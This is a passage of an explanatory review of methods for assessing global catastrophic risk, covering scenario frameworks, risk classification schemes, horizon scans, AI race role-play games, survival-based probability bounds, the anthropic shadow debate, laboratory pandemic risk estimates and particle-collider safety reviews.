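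Scenario lists also favour dramatic events. Bostrom warned of a "good-story bias", in which people who learn about the future from films may overrate dangers that make a good plot and underrate dull ones. In their introduction to *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Hobson (2024) trace the pattern back to ancient flood myths, in which a single disaster punishes human failings and one person, warned in time, survives. They see the same elements in modern stories of a hastily built AI that eliminates humanity, or of survivors waiting out a nuclear winter in a bunker.

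One approach is to make scenario writers explain how an initial event would lead to extinction. Sundaram and Mani describe a 2013 framework by Tonn and Stiefel that requires an extinction scenario to include plausible events, the forces that drive them, people's attempts to adapt, and pathways connecting all of these. Their example begins with the destruction of the world's oil. Food and health systems collapse, and starvation and disease follow. Civilisation then loses its technological base, and the survivors retreat into separate enclaves. The last few people cannot adapt and die in natural disasters.

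A writer using the framework has to explain why survivors fail to save themselves, which an entry on a list can leave out. However, the added detail can make a scenario more convincing while making it less probable. If a scenario has five steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance of happening.

### Classifying risks by how they do their damage

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) proposes breaking every scenario into three parts. The first is the "critical system" that fails, a system whose disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The seven groups of critical systems run from the planet's physical conditions and chemical cycles, through cells, anatomy and whole organisms, to ecosystems and technological systems such as food supply and health care.

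The second part is how the failure spreads around the world. It can travel by wind, ocean currents, or human networks such as air travel and the internet. It spreads even faster if it involves a replicator, something that copies itself, such as a virus or a computer worm. The third part is the failure to prevent or contain the damage, whether by individuals, groups, institutions or the arrangements between institutions.

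The team applied the first two parts to eight scenarios and found that very different causes can do harm in the same way. An asteroid strike, a supervolcano and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so a way to produce food without sunlight would help with all three. Avin and colleagues add that a remedy for several dangers does not automatically deserve priority, because its value also depends on its cost, how well it works and how likely the dangers are.

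In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, first published in 2018, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) start from society's weaknesses. They express existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure, and concentrate on vulnerability and exposure because earlier research had mostly studied hazards.

Some researchers sort vulnerabilities by origin, partly using ideas from law. "Ontological" vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the need for air and food. "Passive" ones result from omission, such as the failure to build a defence against asteroids. "Active" ones result from negligence, as when chip makers leave a security flaw in processors used around the world. "Intentional" ones are maintained for a purpose. For example, a government that keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning accepts a higher risk of accidental war to deter an attack.

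An invented case shows how the two schemes differ from a list. Researchers developing a vaccine alter a respiratory virus and accidentally make it far deadlier. A technician catches it, feels well for ten days and flies to a conference. Bostrom describes a partial precedent, in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mouse pests produced a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The whole invented story would come under one entry on Bostrom's list, "genetically engineered biological agent", whereas the two schemes divide it into parts.

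| What happens | Scheme of Avin and colleagues | Scheme of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The altered virus infects and kills people | Critical system: the human body. Spread: a replicator | Hazard, with exposure created by biological research |
| An understaffed laboratory makes a mistake | Individual and institutional failure | Active vulnerability |
| No outside body monitors the laboratory | Failure beyond the institution | Passive vulnerability |
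| Passengers carry the virus abroad | Spread: human networks | Active vulnerability |
| People distrust official health advice | Failure to contain the damage | Active vulnerability |
| Food and power supplies fail as workers stay at home | Critical system: technological systems | Ontological vulnerability, since people cannot go long without food |

The middle column shows which parts of the story would change if a terrorist had released the virus. Prevention would have failed for different reasons, but the virus would travel through the same airports and threaten the same hospitals. A government can therefore prepare for the later stages without knowing how an outbreak will start. It should also protect power and food supplies, since a long breakdown in these could kill more people than the virus.

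The right-hand column shows weaknesses that existed before anyone altered the virus. Faster vaccine production would not fix poor oversight or public distrust, and Liu and colleagues worry that governments may use a simple technical remedy as an excuse to avoid harder reforms. They also note that people sometimes accept exposure for good reasons. After Hurricane Katrina, the United States spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, knowing the city would remain unsafe. People face a similar choice about international travel, and science cannot settle how much of it they should give up.

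Neither scheme is precise. Liu and colleagues treat travel networks as a vulnerability but the internet as an exposure, and another analyst could reasonably do the opposite. Nobody can calculate their formula, because vulnerability has no agreed unit. Avin and colleagues hope that unusual combinations of systems and spread mechanisms will lead researchers to overlooked dangers, but concede that even an exhaustive search of these combinations would not rule out "black swans", extreme events that nobody anticipated.

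The best evidence that this approach can find something new comes from a study of volcanoes. Bostrom left supervolcanoes off his list because he thought them too unlikely to end humanity, and later work on volcanic catastrophe concentrated on the largest eruptions. In 2021 Lara Mani and two colleagues looked instead for places where society is vulnerable. They compared the locations of active volcanoes with those of shipping lanes, undersea cables and other infrastructure, and identified "pinch points" where even a moderate eruption could disrupt trade or communications worldwide. Sundaram and Mani write that Liu and colleagues' idea of existential vulnerability formed part of the study's framework. The study identified places that a search for the biggest eruptions would miss, though it does not show that an eruption at one of them would kill a tenth of humanity.

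### Slow and indirect routes

Some developments, which Ord calls existential risk factors, could make a catastrophe more likely without causing one directly. His standard example is a war between great powers, which might not itself threaten humanity's survival but could lead the countries involved to develop or use weapons that do.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply this idea to AI systems far less capable than people. They examine how effects that other researchers have documented might increase the danger from nuclear weapons, pandemics and other known sources. Governments that believe they are in an AI race may neglect safety, cooperate less on other threats and spend more on autonomous weapons. AI surveillance also gives states more power over their citizens.

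Technology companies can also gain power over states. In February 2021, when Australia proposed making platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The dispute, which ended in an agreement, shows that a large company can put pressure on a government, but the claim that this pressure makes an existential catastrophe more likely is conjecture.

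Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say little about AI's benefits because their purpose is to identify harmful pathways. Their analysis therefore cannot show whether present-day AI raises or lowers existential risk overall. The same system may do both. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance that helps the authorities catch someone engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or reveal the location of nuclear forces a country relies on to deter attack.

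Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that lesser harms could add up to a catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, a very powerful AI system causes an abrupt event that destroys humanity or its prospects. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken societies until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, discrimination, mass surveillance and job losses from automation.

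Someone who accepts only the decisive hypothesis will concentrate on controlling the most advanced AI systems. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, protecting elections or repairing trust in institutions could also reduce existential risk. Kasirzadeh hopes this broader view will bring together researchers who study AI's present social harms and those who fear extinction, who have often been at odds.

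Earlier writers gave some attention to gradual disaster. Bostrom's "whimpers" are slow by definition, although he set them in a distant posthuman future. Kasirzadeh adds a slow route that could start with current technology. The weak point of her account is the threshold at which accumulated damage becomes irreversible. She suggests that historical precedents, expert judgement and continuous monitoring could help to set it, but leaves that work to others. Without a threshold, it is hard to distinguish a society that is approaching collapse from one in temporary difficulty.

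Other researchers study the world economy and its institutions as a single system that can turn a small shock into a large one. Sundaram and Mani summarise a 2025 framework by Arnscheidt and colleagues, whose four parts are hazards, vulnerabilities, amplification and latent risk. Amplification makes the final damage much larger than the direct impact. For example, when a container ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the delays cost billions of dollars in trade far from Egypt.

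A latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. For example, governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere while greenhouse gases continue to build up. If a war then stopped the spraying, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly. Anyone who assessed the programme only while it was running would miss this danger.

It is harder to say whether a more connected world is more dangerous overall. Trade lets a country with a failed harvest buy food elsewhere, but it also lets a large failure spread. Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam, who study complex systems, compare this to tying together a hundred ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder becomes less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. Researchers can use a framework to identify these opposing effects, but they need data or a model to find out which is larger.

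### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is a structured search by experts for developments that may matter but have received little attention. Most scans in this field use a version of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War. Participants give their judgements anonymously, see how the group responded and then judge again. Anonymity stops senior or talkative people from dominating and makes it easier for participants to change their minds.

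In a typical scan, each participant first submits short descriptions of a few developments, often after asking colleagues for ideas. The organisers merge duplicates and circulate the list without the proposers' names. Everyone then scores the items privately, and the organisers drop the lowest-scoring ones. Next, participants look into items that other people proposed and meet to discuss what they found. They then score the remaining items again in private, and the top ones form the published list.

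The way organisers combine the scores can change the result. Suppose one participant gives three issues 900, 850 and 800 points, while another gives them 100, 300 and 600. The averages are 500, 575 and 700, which rank the issues in the second participant's order because that person used more of the scale. If the organisers convert the scores to rankings first, the three issues tie. Many scans therefore use rankings or a similar adjustment.

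Bonnie Wintle and colleagues published a scan of this kind in 2017 as *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*. They narrowed 70 issues to 20, looking for those that were emerging, could have a global impact and were little known outside the field. The *Bioengineering Horizon Scan 2020*, which Beard and Hobson include in their anthology, repeated the exercise with a larger and more international group of 38 participants and also ended with 20 issues. These included the regulation of genomic data, the malicious use of chemicals that act on the brain, and gene drives in agriculture, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population. The list also included opportunities, such as crops for a changing climate.

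Because the criteria favour novelty, a familiar and deadly threat such as smallpox could score lower than an obscure one, so a high score does not mean that the panel considers a threat especially dangerous. The panel can also consider only the ideas its members bring, which is a good reason to recruit widely.

A 2024 scan by Dal Prá and colleagues covered global catastrophic risks in general. According to Jehn and colleagues, it aimed to identify risks that researchers had not explored enough. A broad panel suits that aim well, but it has little time for each item. Specialists sometimes find a danger by studying one proposal closely. Biologists did this before warning in 2024 about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

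To learn whether scans work, researchers would have to check years later both the issues a panel chose and those it rejected. A few correct picks are weak evidence, since any list of 20 varied developments is likely to include something that later becomes important. Estimating the probability of a threat is a separate task, for which researchers use expert panels differently.

### Role-play exercises

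Scans produce separate issues, but some dangers arise from how people respond to one another. Beard and Hobson's anthology includes two methods for exploring these dangers. In ParEvo, participants write branching stories about the future by extending one another's storylines, some of which die out, and then evaluate the results. In the other method, players act out a developing situation. Shahar Avin argues in a chapter that researchers should do much more of this role-play for AI.

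Avin helped develop *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. They choose what to develop, bargain with one another and deal with the results of their moves, which facilitators decide. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws lessons from 43 games run over four years.

They report that races between teams were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players reached international agreements, but these often came under strain. Companies' interests could conflict with those of their governments. Cybersecurity mattered more than one might expect from discussions of AI policy, since a team could lose its lead if its technology was stolen. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game dramatically.

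These lessons come from the people who ran the games, some of whom also designed the rules. If the rules make AI advance quickly and reward the team in front, players have good reason to race. Even if all 43 games had ended in disaster, that would not show that a real AI race probably would. The games are more useful for showing how sensible decisions by each team can lead to an outcome none of them wanted, and for finding moves the designers had not considered. Researchers could test how far a lesson depends on the rules by changing one of them, such as how easily teams can check that others are keeping an agreement, and seeing whether new groups of players still race.

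## What accidents, near misses and human survival show about probability

Lists, scans and games can show how a catastrophe might happen, but a government choosing between dangers also needs some idea of how likely each one is. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can calculate a base rate for it. Instead, researchers count the years humanity has survived, smaller disasters of the same kind, accidents that could start a larger disaster, or near misses. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published probability claims and rated simple methods of this kind low for rigour. They complain that researchers can draw very different numbers from the same data.

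### The survival bound

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of human history to put a ceiling on the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has discovered. Suppose natural events have the same chance *m* of wiping out humanity every year. Fossils from Ethiopia show that modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is

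(1 − *m*)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

If *m* is 1 in a million, the chance is 82%. The chance falls to 10% if *m* is 1 in 87,000, and to about one in a million if *m* is 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Over a century, these upper limits are about 1 in 870 and 1 in 140.

The 10% is the chance of surviving if the risk is 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk is that high. The chance that the risk is that high also depends on what someone believed before looking at the record. Someone who was already nearly certain that the risk was high could still think so afterward, although a one-in-a-million result would change almost any starting opinion.

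A longer record gives a lower ceiling. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, which lowers the 10% figure to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 a century for natural risks is close to this. But the longer record is easier to dispute, because several species within the genus died out.

Other evidence is consistent with the ceiling. The highest estimate the team collected for typical mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material are a possible exception, since one estimate has them happening every 17,000 years, but they do not seem to threaten extinction. The largest eruption of the past 2 million years came 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South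 Africa thrived before and after it.

The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk over human history. People have lived with nuclear weapons for just 81 years. The same calculation for 81 years rules out, at the 10% level, only yearly risks above about 2.8%. A yearly risk of 2.8% would make extinction within a century about 94% likely.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are much larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest upper bound on natural risk. This comparison depends on Kennedy's impression and an assumed chance that nuclear war causes extinction, so it is much weaker evidence than the bound.

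Some dangers are partly natural, such as a new disease that spreads by plane. Anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it was for our ancestors.

### The anthropic shadow

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that it makes people underestimate the risk of the worst natural disasters. In their example, 200 planets with early humans each have a 50% chance of a huge eruption over a million years, and people survive one eruption in ten. A hundred planets have an eruption, and people survive on ten of those and on all hundred of the others. Of the 110 planets where people are left to study the rocks, only ten, or 9%, show an eruption,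 although the true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

If nobody could survive an event, no surviving planet would have one in its history, however often such events happen. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should place no confidence in historical estimates of how likely such events are. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had already made a similar point in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), which concerns events that might destroy the Earth or even the universe. They estimated the rate from when habitable planets form rather than from the Earth's survival.

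Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this bias affects their bound. If a species needs a long time to develop science, every species that does so will find a long history behind it, however high the risk of extinction. But suppose science arises by chance and natural disasters usually end a species within 1,000 years. The few species that develop science would then do so unusually fast, and would typically find only about 1,000 years of history behind them. A record of 200,000 years would therefore still be strong evidence against such a high risk. In the model where science arises by chance, correcting for the bias raises the ceiling from 1 in 87,000 to at most 1 in 53,000.

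The bias is severe only if science almost never develops early. The team finds that implausible, partly because artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the correction altogether. He argues that beliefs should depend on the evidence people have, whether or not they could have had different evidence. Survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.

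The planets can illustrate this too. Suppose geologists look back over eleven periods of a million years and find one eruption. If the chance of an eruption was 50% per period, people had a 0.14% chance of surviving all eleven periods. If it was 1 in 11, they had a 39% chance. Taking the eruption into account, the record is about 72 times as likely at the lower rate. The one-in-ten chance of surviving the eruption reduces the probability of the record by the same factor at both rates, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The geologists should estimate the rate at about 1 in 11, just as they would estimate the bias of a coin from its tosses.

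On this view, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues corrected for a bias that did not exist. They took as given that humans had developed science, then asked what 200,000 years of survival added to the evidence about extinction risk. But humans had to survive to develop science, so the development of science is also evidence of low risk. When Thomas includes that evidence, he gets the original ceiling on the risk again, even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop.

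Thomas argues that our existence is evidence about eruptions on Earth, even if observers were bound to arise on some planet. He imagines Jill, a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety. She could have seen its people die out, so their survival is clearly evidence for her. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of volcanic risk. He expects controversy over trusting ordinary chances even when the outcome affects how many observers exist. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, also doubts that observers need special treatment, because the same selection problem can affect any set of things.

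Thomas has the better argument, but the correction he rejects would usually change the upper bound on risk inferred from human survival by less than a factor of two. The disagreement matters more for events that would certainly kill everyone, for which Ćirković and colleagues would have researchers ignore the historical record.

### Could a laboratory start a pandemic?

To estimate the probability of a human-made disaster, researchers often divide it into steps and multiply the probabilities of each. A dispute over influenza experiments shows how much can go wrong with this method. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Shortly after the US government paused new funding for such experiments, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To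 Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the chance that such an experiment would start a pandemic.

One estimate of the risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic began with American records of work on dangerous pathogens, which showed four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at the second-highest biosafety level, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. A simulation and some simpler models gave a 5–60% chance that a worker infected with a transmissible flu virus would start an outbreak that escaped control and spread worldwide. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01–0.1% per laboratory per year.

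If a pandemic infected 24–38% of 7 billion people and killed 1–60% of those infected, between 17 million and 1.6 billion would die. The paper gives the lower figure as 2 million, apparently a slip for 20 million, which fits its expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier multiplied the same two probabilities for his own laboratory and got between 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ and 3 × 10⁻¹² per worker per year. With ten workers, he wrote, an infection that spread to others would happen far less often than once in 33 billion years. His estimate is about 40 million times lower than that of Lipsitch and Inglesby, who responded in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015). The table breaks down the difference.

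| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Objection from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| Count only viral infections (none on record, treated as fewer than one) | 4 | The total of laboratory-years still includes work on bacteria |
| Count ten workers, against an American average of 34 per laboratory | 3.4 | People with access differ greatly in how long they spend inside |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
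| Vaccination prevents infection | 2.9 | The accident record already reflects vaccination for many pathogens |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 | The record reflects prompt treatment too, and the drugs may not work on an altered virus |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic, if anyone detects the infection |
| Exposed workers go into quarantine | 100 | No data support the number, and somebody must notice the exposure |
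| A ferret-adapted virus spreads less well in people | 2 | The experiments were meant to show what could spread in people |

The first two adjustments concern how to count the accident record and account for a factor of only about 14. The other six lower the estimate by a factor of nearly 3 million, and they come mostly from judgements about safety measures and the virus.

When no viral infections occur in 70,000 worker-years, a standard rule gives a 95% confidence interval from zero to 3 in 70,000 per year, so the true rate could be higher than 1 in 70,000. The survival bound uses the same reasoning. A different set of records, from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. That is around 175 times the rate per worker implied by the four infections, partly because the per-worker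 rate counts many people who have permission to enter a laboratory but seldom work there.

Fouchier's largest reductions also depend on one another, because quarantine and antiviral drugs help only if somebody notices the exposure. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, quarantine could not cut the total chance of spread by more than a factor of ten, however well it worked in the other nine cases. Infected material can also leave the building, as in three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which staff removed dangerous samples from secure laboratories because they wrongly believed them harmless or uncontaminated.

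A few months later, in his *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015), Fouchier conceded that his factor of ten for safety measures needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some strains, and that his precautions could not rule out deliberate theft. He still did not regard such concerns as valid grounds for restricting the research. In his earlier letter, he had pointed out that a decade of such transmission studies had produced no recorded infections.

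Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is also rough. The accident record supports their first number, but the chance of worldwide spread comes from models, and they accepted that a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. Their estimate is still more useful than Fouchier's, which is so low that even a small chance of a mistake in his analysis would outweigh it. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that his analysis is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, that adds 1 in 10 million to the yearly risk, over 3,000 times his highest figure for the laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite earlier work by Ord and colleagues for the point that the chance of a model being wrong can exceed the tiny probability it produces.

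Small yearly risks also accumulate. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites a count of 14 laboratories working on modified bird flu in 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories working for ten years would have a roughly 1–13% chance of starting a pandemic. The paper also lists laboratory-linked SARS outbreaks in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. These show that viruses can escape, but none of the outbreaks became a pandemic.

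### From small attacks to large ones

Accident records are little help in estimating the risk from people who want to cause a pandemic. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) made rough estimates of the risk of human extinction from biological weapons. In one approach, they extrapolated from past attacks, assuming that deaths from biological warfare and terrorism follow a power law. Under a power law, attacks become rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the death toll.

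A hypothetical record shows how much the estimate depends on that factor and on the choice of curve. Suppose one attack in a hundred kills at least 1,000 people, and we want to estimate the share that kills at least a billion.

| Assumed distribution | Share of attacks that kill at least a billion |
|---|---|
| Power law, 3.2 times rarer for each tenfold increase | 1 in 100,000 |
| Power law, 10 times rarer for each tenfold increase | 1 in 100 million |
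| Exponential, 100 times rarer for each additional 1,000 deaths | Effectively none (a decimal point and about two million zeros) |

The three curves agree about attacks that kill 1,000 people. A record of real attacks would help researchers choose between them, but the largest attacks are the rarest, so there is least evidence where the curves differ most. Beard and colleagues note that studies of related dangers have made different choices, with one assuming an exponential distribution of deaths from influenza pandemics and another assuming a power law for solar flares. Another researcher compared the power-law result with his own estimate for a severe solar storm and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

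Using the power law also means assuming that large attacks are like small ones on a bigger scale. Past poisonings may reveal very little about an engineered pandemic, because a poison harms only the people it reaches, while a contagious virus can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) explains that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Someone extrapolating from death tolls must therefore separately guess whether the last survivors could recover.

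### Counting near misses

Near misses can add information when disasters are rare. Beard and colleagues describe an argument by the risk analyst Gordon Woo, with an example about asteroids. If asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth once in 250 years on average, there is a 67% chance that a given century will have no impact. Someone who counted only impacts might then conclude there was no danger. But if we ignore gravity, asteroids would pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre about a hundred times as often as they hit it. Astronomers could expect about 40 such passes in a century and use them to estimate the rate of impacts.

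Nuclear near misses are harder to use because researchers cannot use geometry to convert them into a number of wars. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. One analyst might conclude that his judgement prevented a war. Another might point out that Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and that his superiors might well have waited for radar to confirm the attack. A third might focus on the timing, because an alarm that officers dismiss in a calm month could be disastrous during a crisis.

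The engineer Martin Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war starting from a crisis like the one over Cuba by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events. There is no record of the later events, because no such crisis has led to nuclear war. If one crisis of this kind occurs in 81 years, Kennedy's odds of between one in three and even imply a yearly risk of about 0.4–0.6%. If the chance of war was instead 1 in 50, the yearly risk is about 0.025%. Analysts can count past crises, but they have to judge how close each one came to war. Governments may also learn from near misses. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, so estimates based on the Cuban crisis may overstate the danger of later ones.

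The influenza dispute included the same disagreement. Lipsitch and Inglesby treated the incidents at the CDC as evidence that laboratories are less safe than their infection records suggest. Fouchier replied that it was unclear how incidents that infected nobody should affect his calculations. The incidents would not change a simple count of infections, but they showed a way for a virus to bypass the safeguards included in his calculations.

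### Technologies with no record

A new technology has a short history, and a few years without a disaster are weak evidence that it is safe. If a technology had a 20% chance of causing a disaster each year, there would still be an 11% chance of ten years without one. The record also becomes less relevant as the technology changes. The survival bound works because our ancestors faced about the same risk from asteroids and volcanoes as we do, but a safe decade with one generation of AI systems need not mean that a more capable generation will be safe.

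Records can still show how often trained staff make mistakes, fail to notice accidents or ignore rules, and these failures could contribute to a disaster with almost any technology. But if one step towards a disaster has never happened, researchers have to estimate its probability by other means, and uncertainty about that step can make the overall estimate very uncertain, however much they know about the other steps. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has used past failures of AI systems to predict future ones, but according to Beard and colleagues he did not give a probability. A list of past failures is good evidence that more will follow. Estimating how bad the worst will be would require assuming a distribution of severity, as with biological attacks, and there have been no large AI disasters to check that assumption against.

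The lack of a record is no reason to dismiss a danger. In 1919 nobody had data for estimating the risk of nuclear war, but the first atomic bomb was built 26 years later.

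## Models of catastrophes that have never happened

When a step towards disaster has never happened, researchers can model it and work out the implications. Physicists have done this in great detail for particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. Similar fears arose in 2008, when CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, was finishing the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

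### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

People worried that a collision in a particle collider might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. Others feared it might tip empty space into a state of lower energy, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A third fear was that it might produce a "strangelet", a speck of matter containing particles called strange quarks, which might turn each nucleus it touched into more strange matter.

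In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues set out four conditions for a strangelet, a tiny lump of strange matter, to be dangerous. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and strangelets would have to last long enough to do harm. RHIC would have to be able to make them, and they would need a negative charge, because positive ones would repel ordinary nuclei. The team thought each condition unlikely and considered the theory alone enough to show that RHIC was safe.

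Jaffe and colleagues also looked for evidence that depended less on theory, using cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times in 5 billion years, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up before it could do damage, while one made in a collider could be almost at rest. If only collisions between gold nuclei at RHIC's energy can make strangelets, and only slow ones, the Moon's survival puts no useful limit on the risk. Jaffe and colleagues were sceptical of these assumptions but could not rule them out by observation.

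The physicist Adrian Kent objected to how the reviewers had interpreted their limits. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), he pointed out that another team's limit of 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten-year life still allowed an expected 120 deaths in a world of 6 billion people. The most cautious limit from the Moon, 1 in 100,000, allowed 60,000. These numbers are upper limits, and the true risk could be zero, but Kent complained that physicists had presented the limits as reassuring on their own.

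The first version of the RHIC review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suggests how this mistake may have arisen. On the review's most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 on the Moon, and its survival would be practically impossible. But if RHIC had a 1-in-10,000 chance of making one, cosmic rays would have made only one on the Moon on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping. Its survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size. The reviewers withdrew their reassuring descriptions of the limits after Kent's criticism.

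In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom addressed the further problem that nobody could observe a past disaster that had destroyed the Earth. For black holes and strangelets, they used the survival of other planets and very old stars as evidence. A change in empty space would leave no planets or stars to observe, so they used when the Earth formed instead. If these changes often destroyed regions of the universe, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If the average time to destruction were less than 1.1 billion years, observers would have less than a 0.1% chance of living on a planet that formed so late.

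This limits natural catastrophes to roughly one per billion years. The RHIC review had suggested that such events would occur naturally at least a thousand times as often as in colliders, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the yearly risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²). The calculation does not apply to engineered viruses or advanced AI, because nature has not already produced equivalents of them.

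In 1999 Frank Wilczek, one of the RHIC reviewers, argued that the collider could not make black holes, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to create microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, though by 2008 no experiment had detected that radiation directly.

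The LHC's safety reviewers asked what would happen if black holes made by the collider did not evaporate. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already caused as many comparable collisions as about 100,000 LHC research programmes would. But black holes made by cosmic rays would move faster than those made at the LHC, and any without an electric charge might fly straight through the planet. Charged ones would slow down and stop inside it.

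Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, used white dwarfs and neutron stars to test whether such black holes could threaten the Earth. These stars are dense enough to stop even uncharged black holes. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. If this is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth during the Sun's lifetime. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so black holes that grew fast enough to endanger the Earth would already have destroyed these stars. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, later used similar reasoning to assess a proposed collider with about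 seven times the LHC's energy.

This is a much stronger case than a calculation that depends on Hawking radiation alone. However, four of the five LHC reviewers, including Mangano, worked at CERN. Kent had recommended that experts with no stake in an experiment help judge its safety.

### When the safety argument might be wrong

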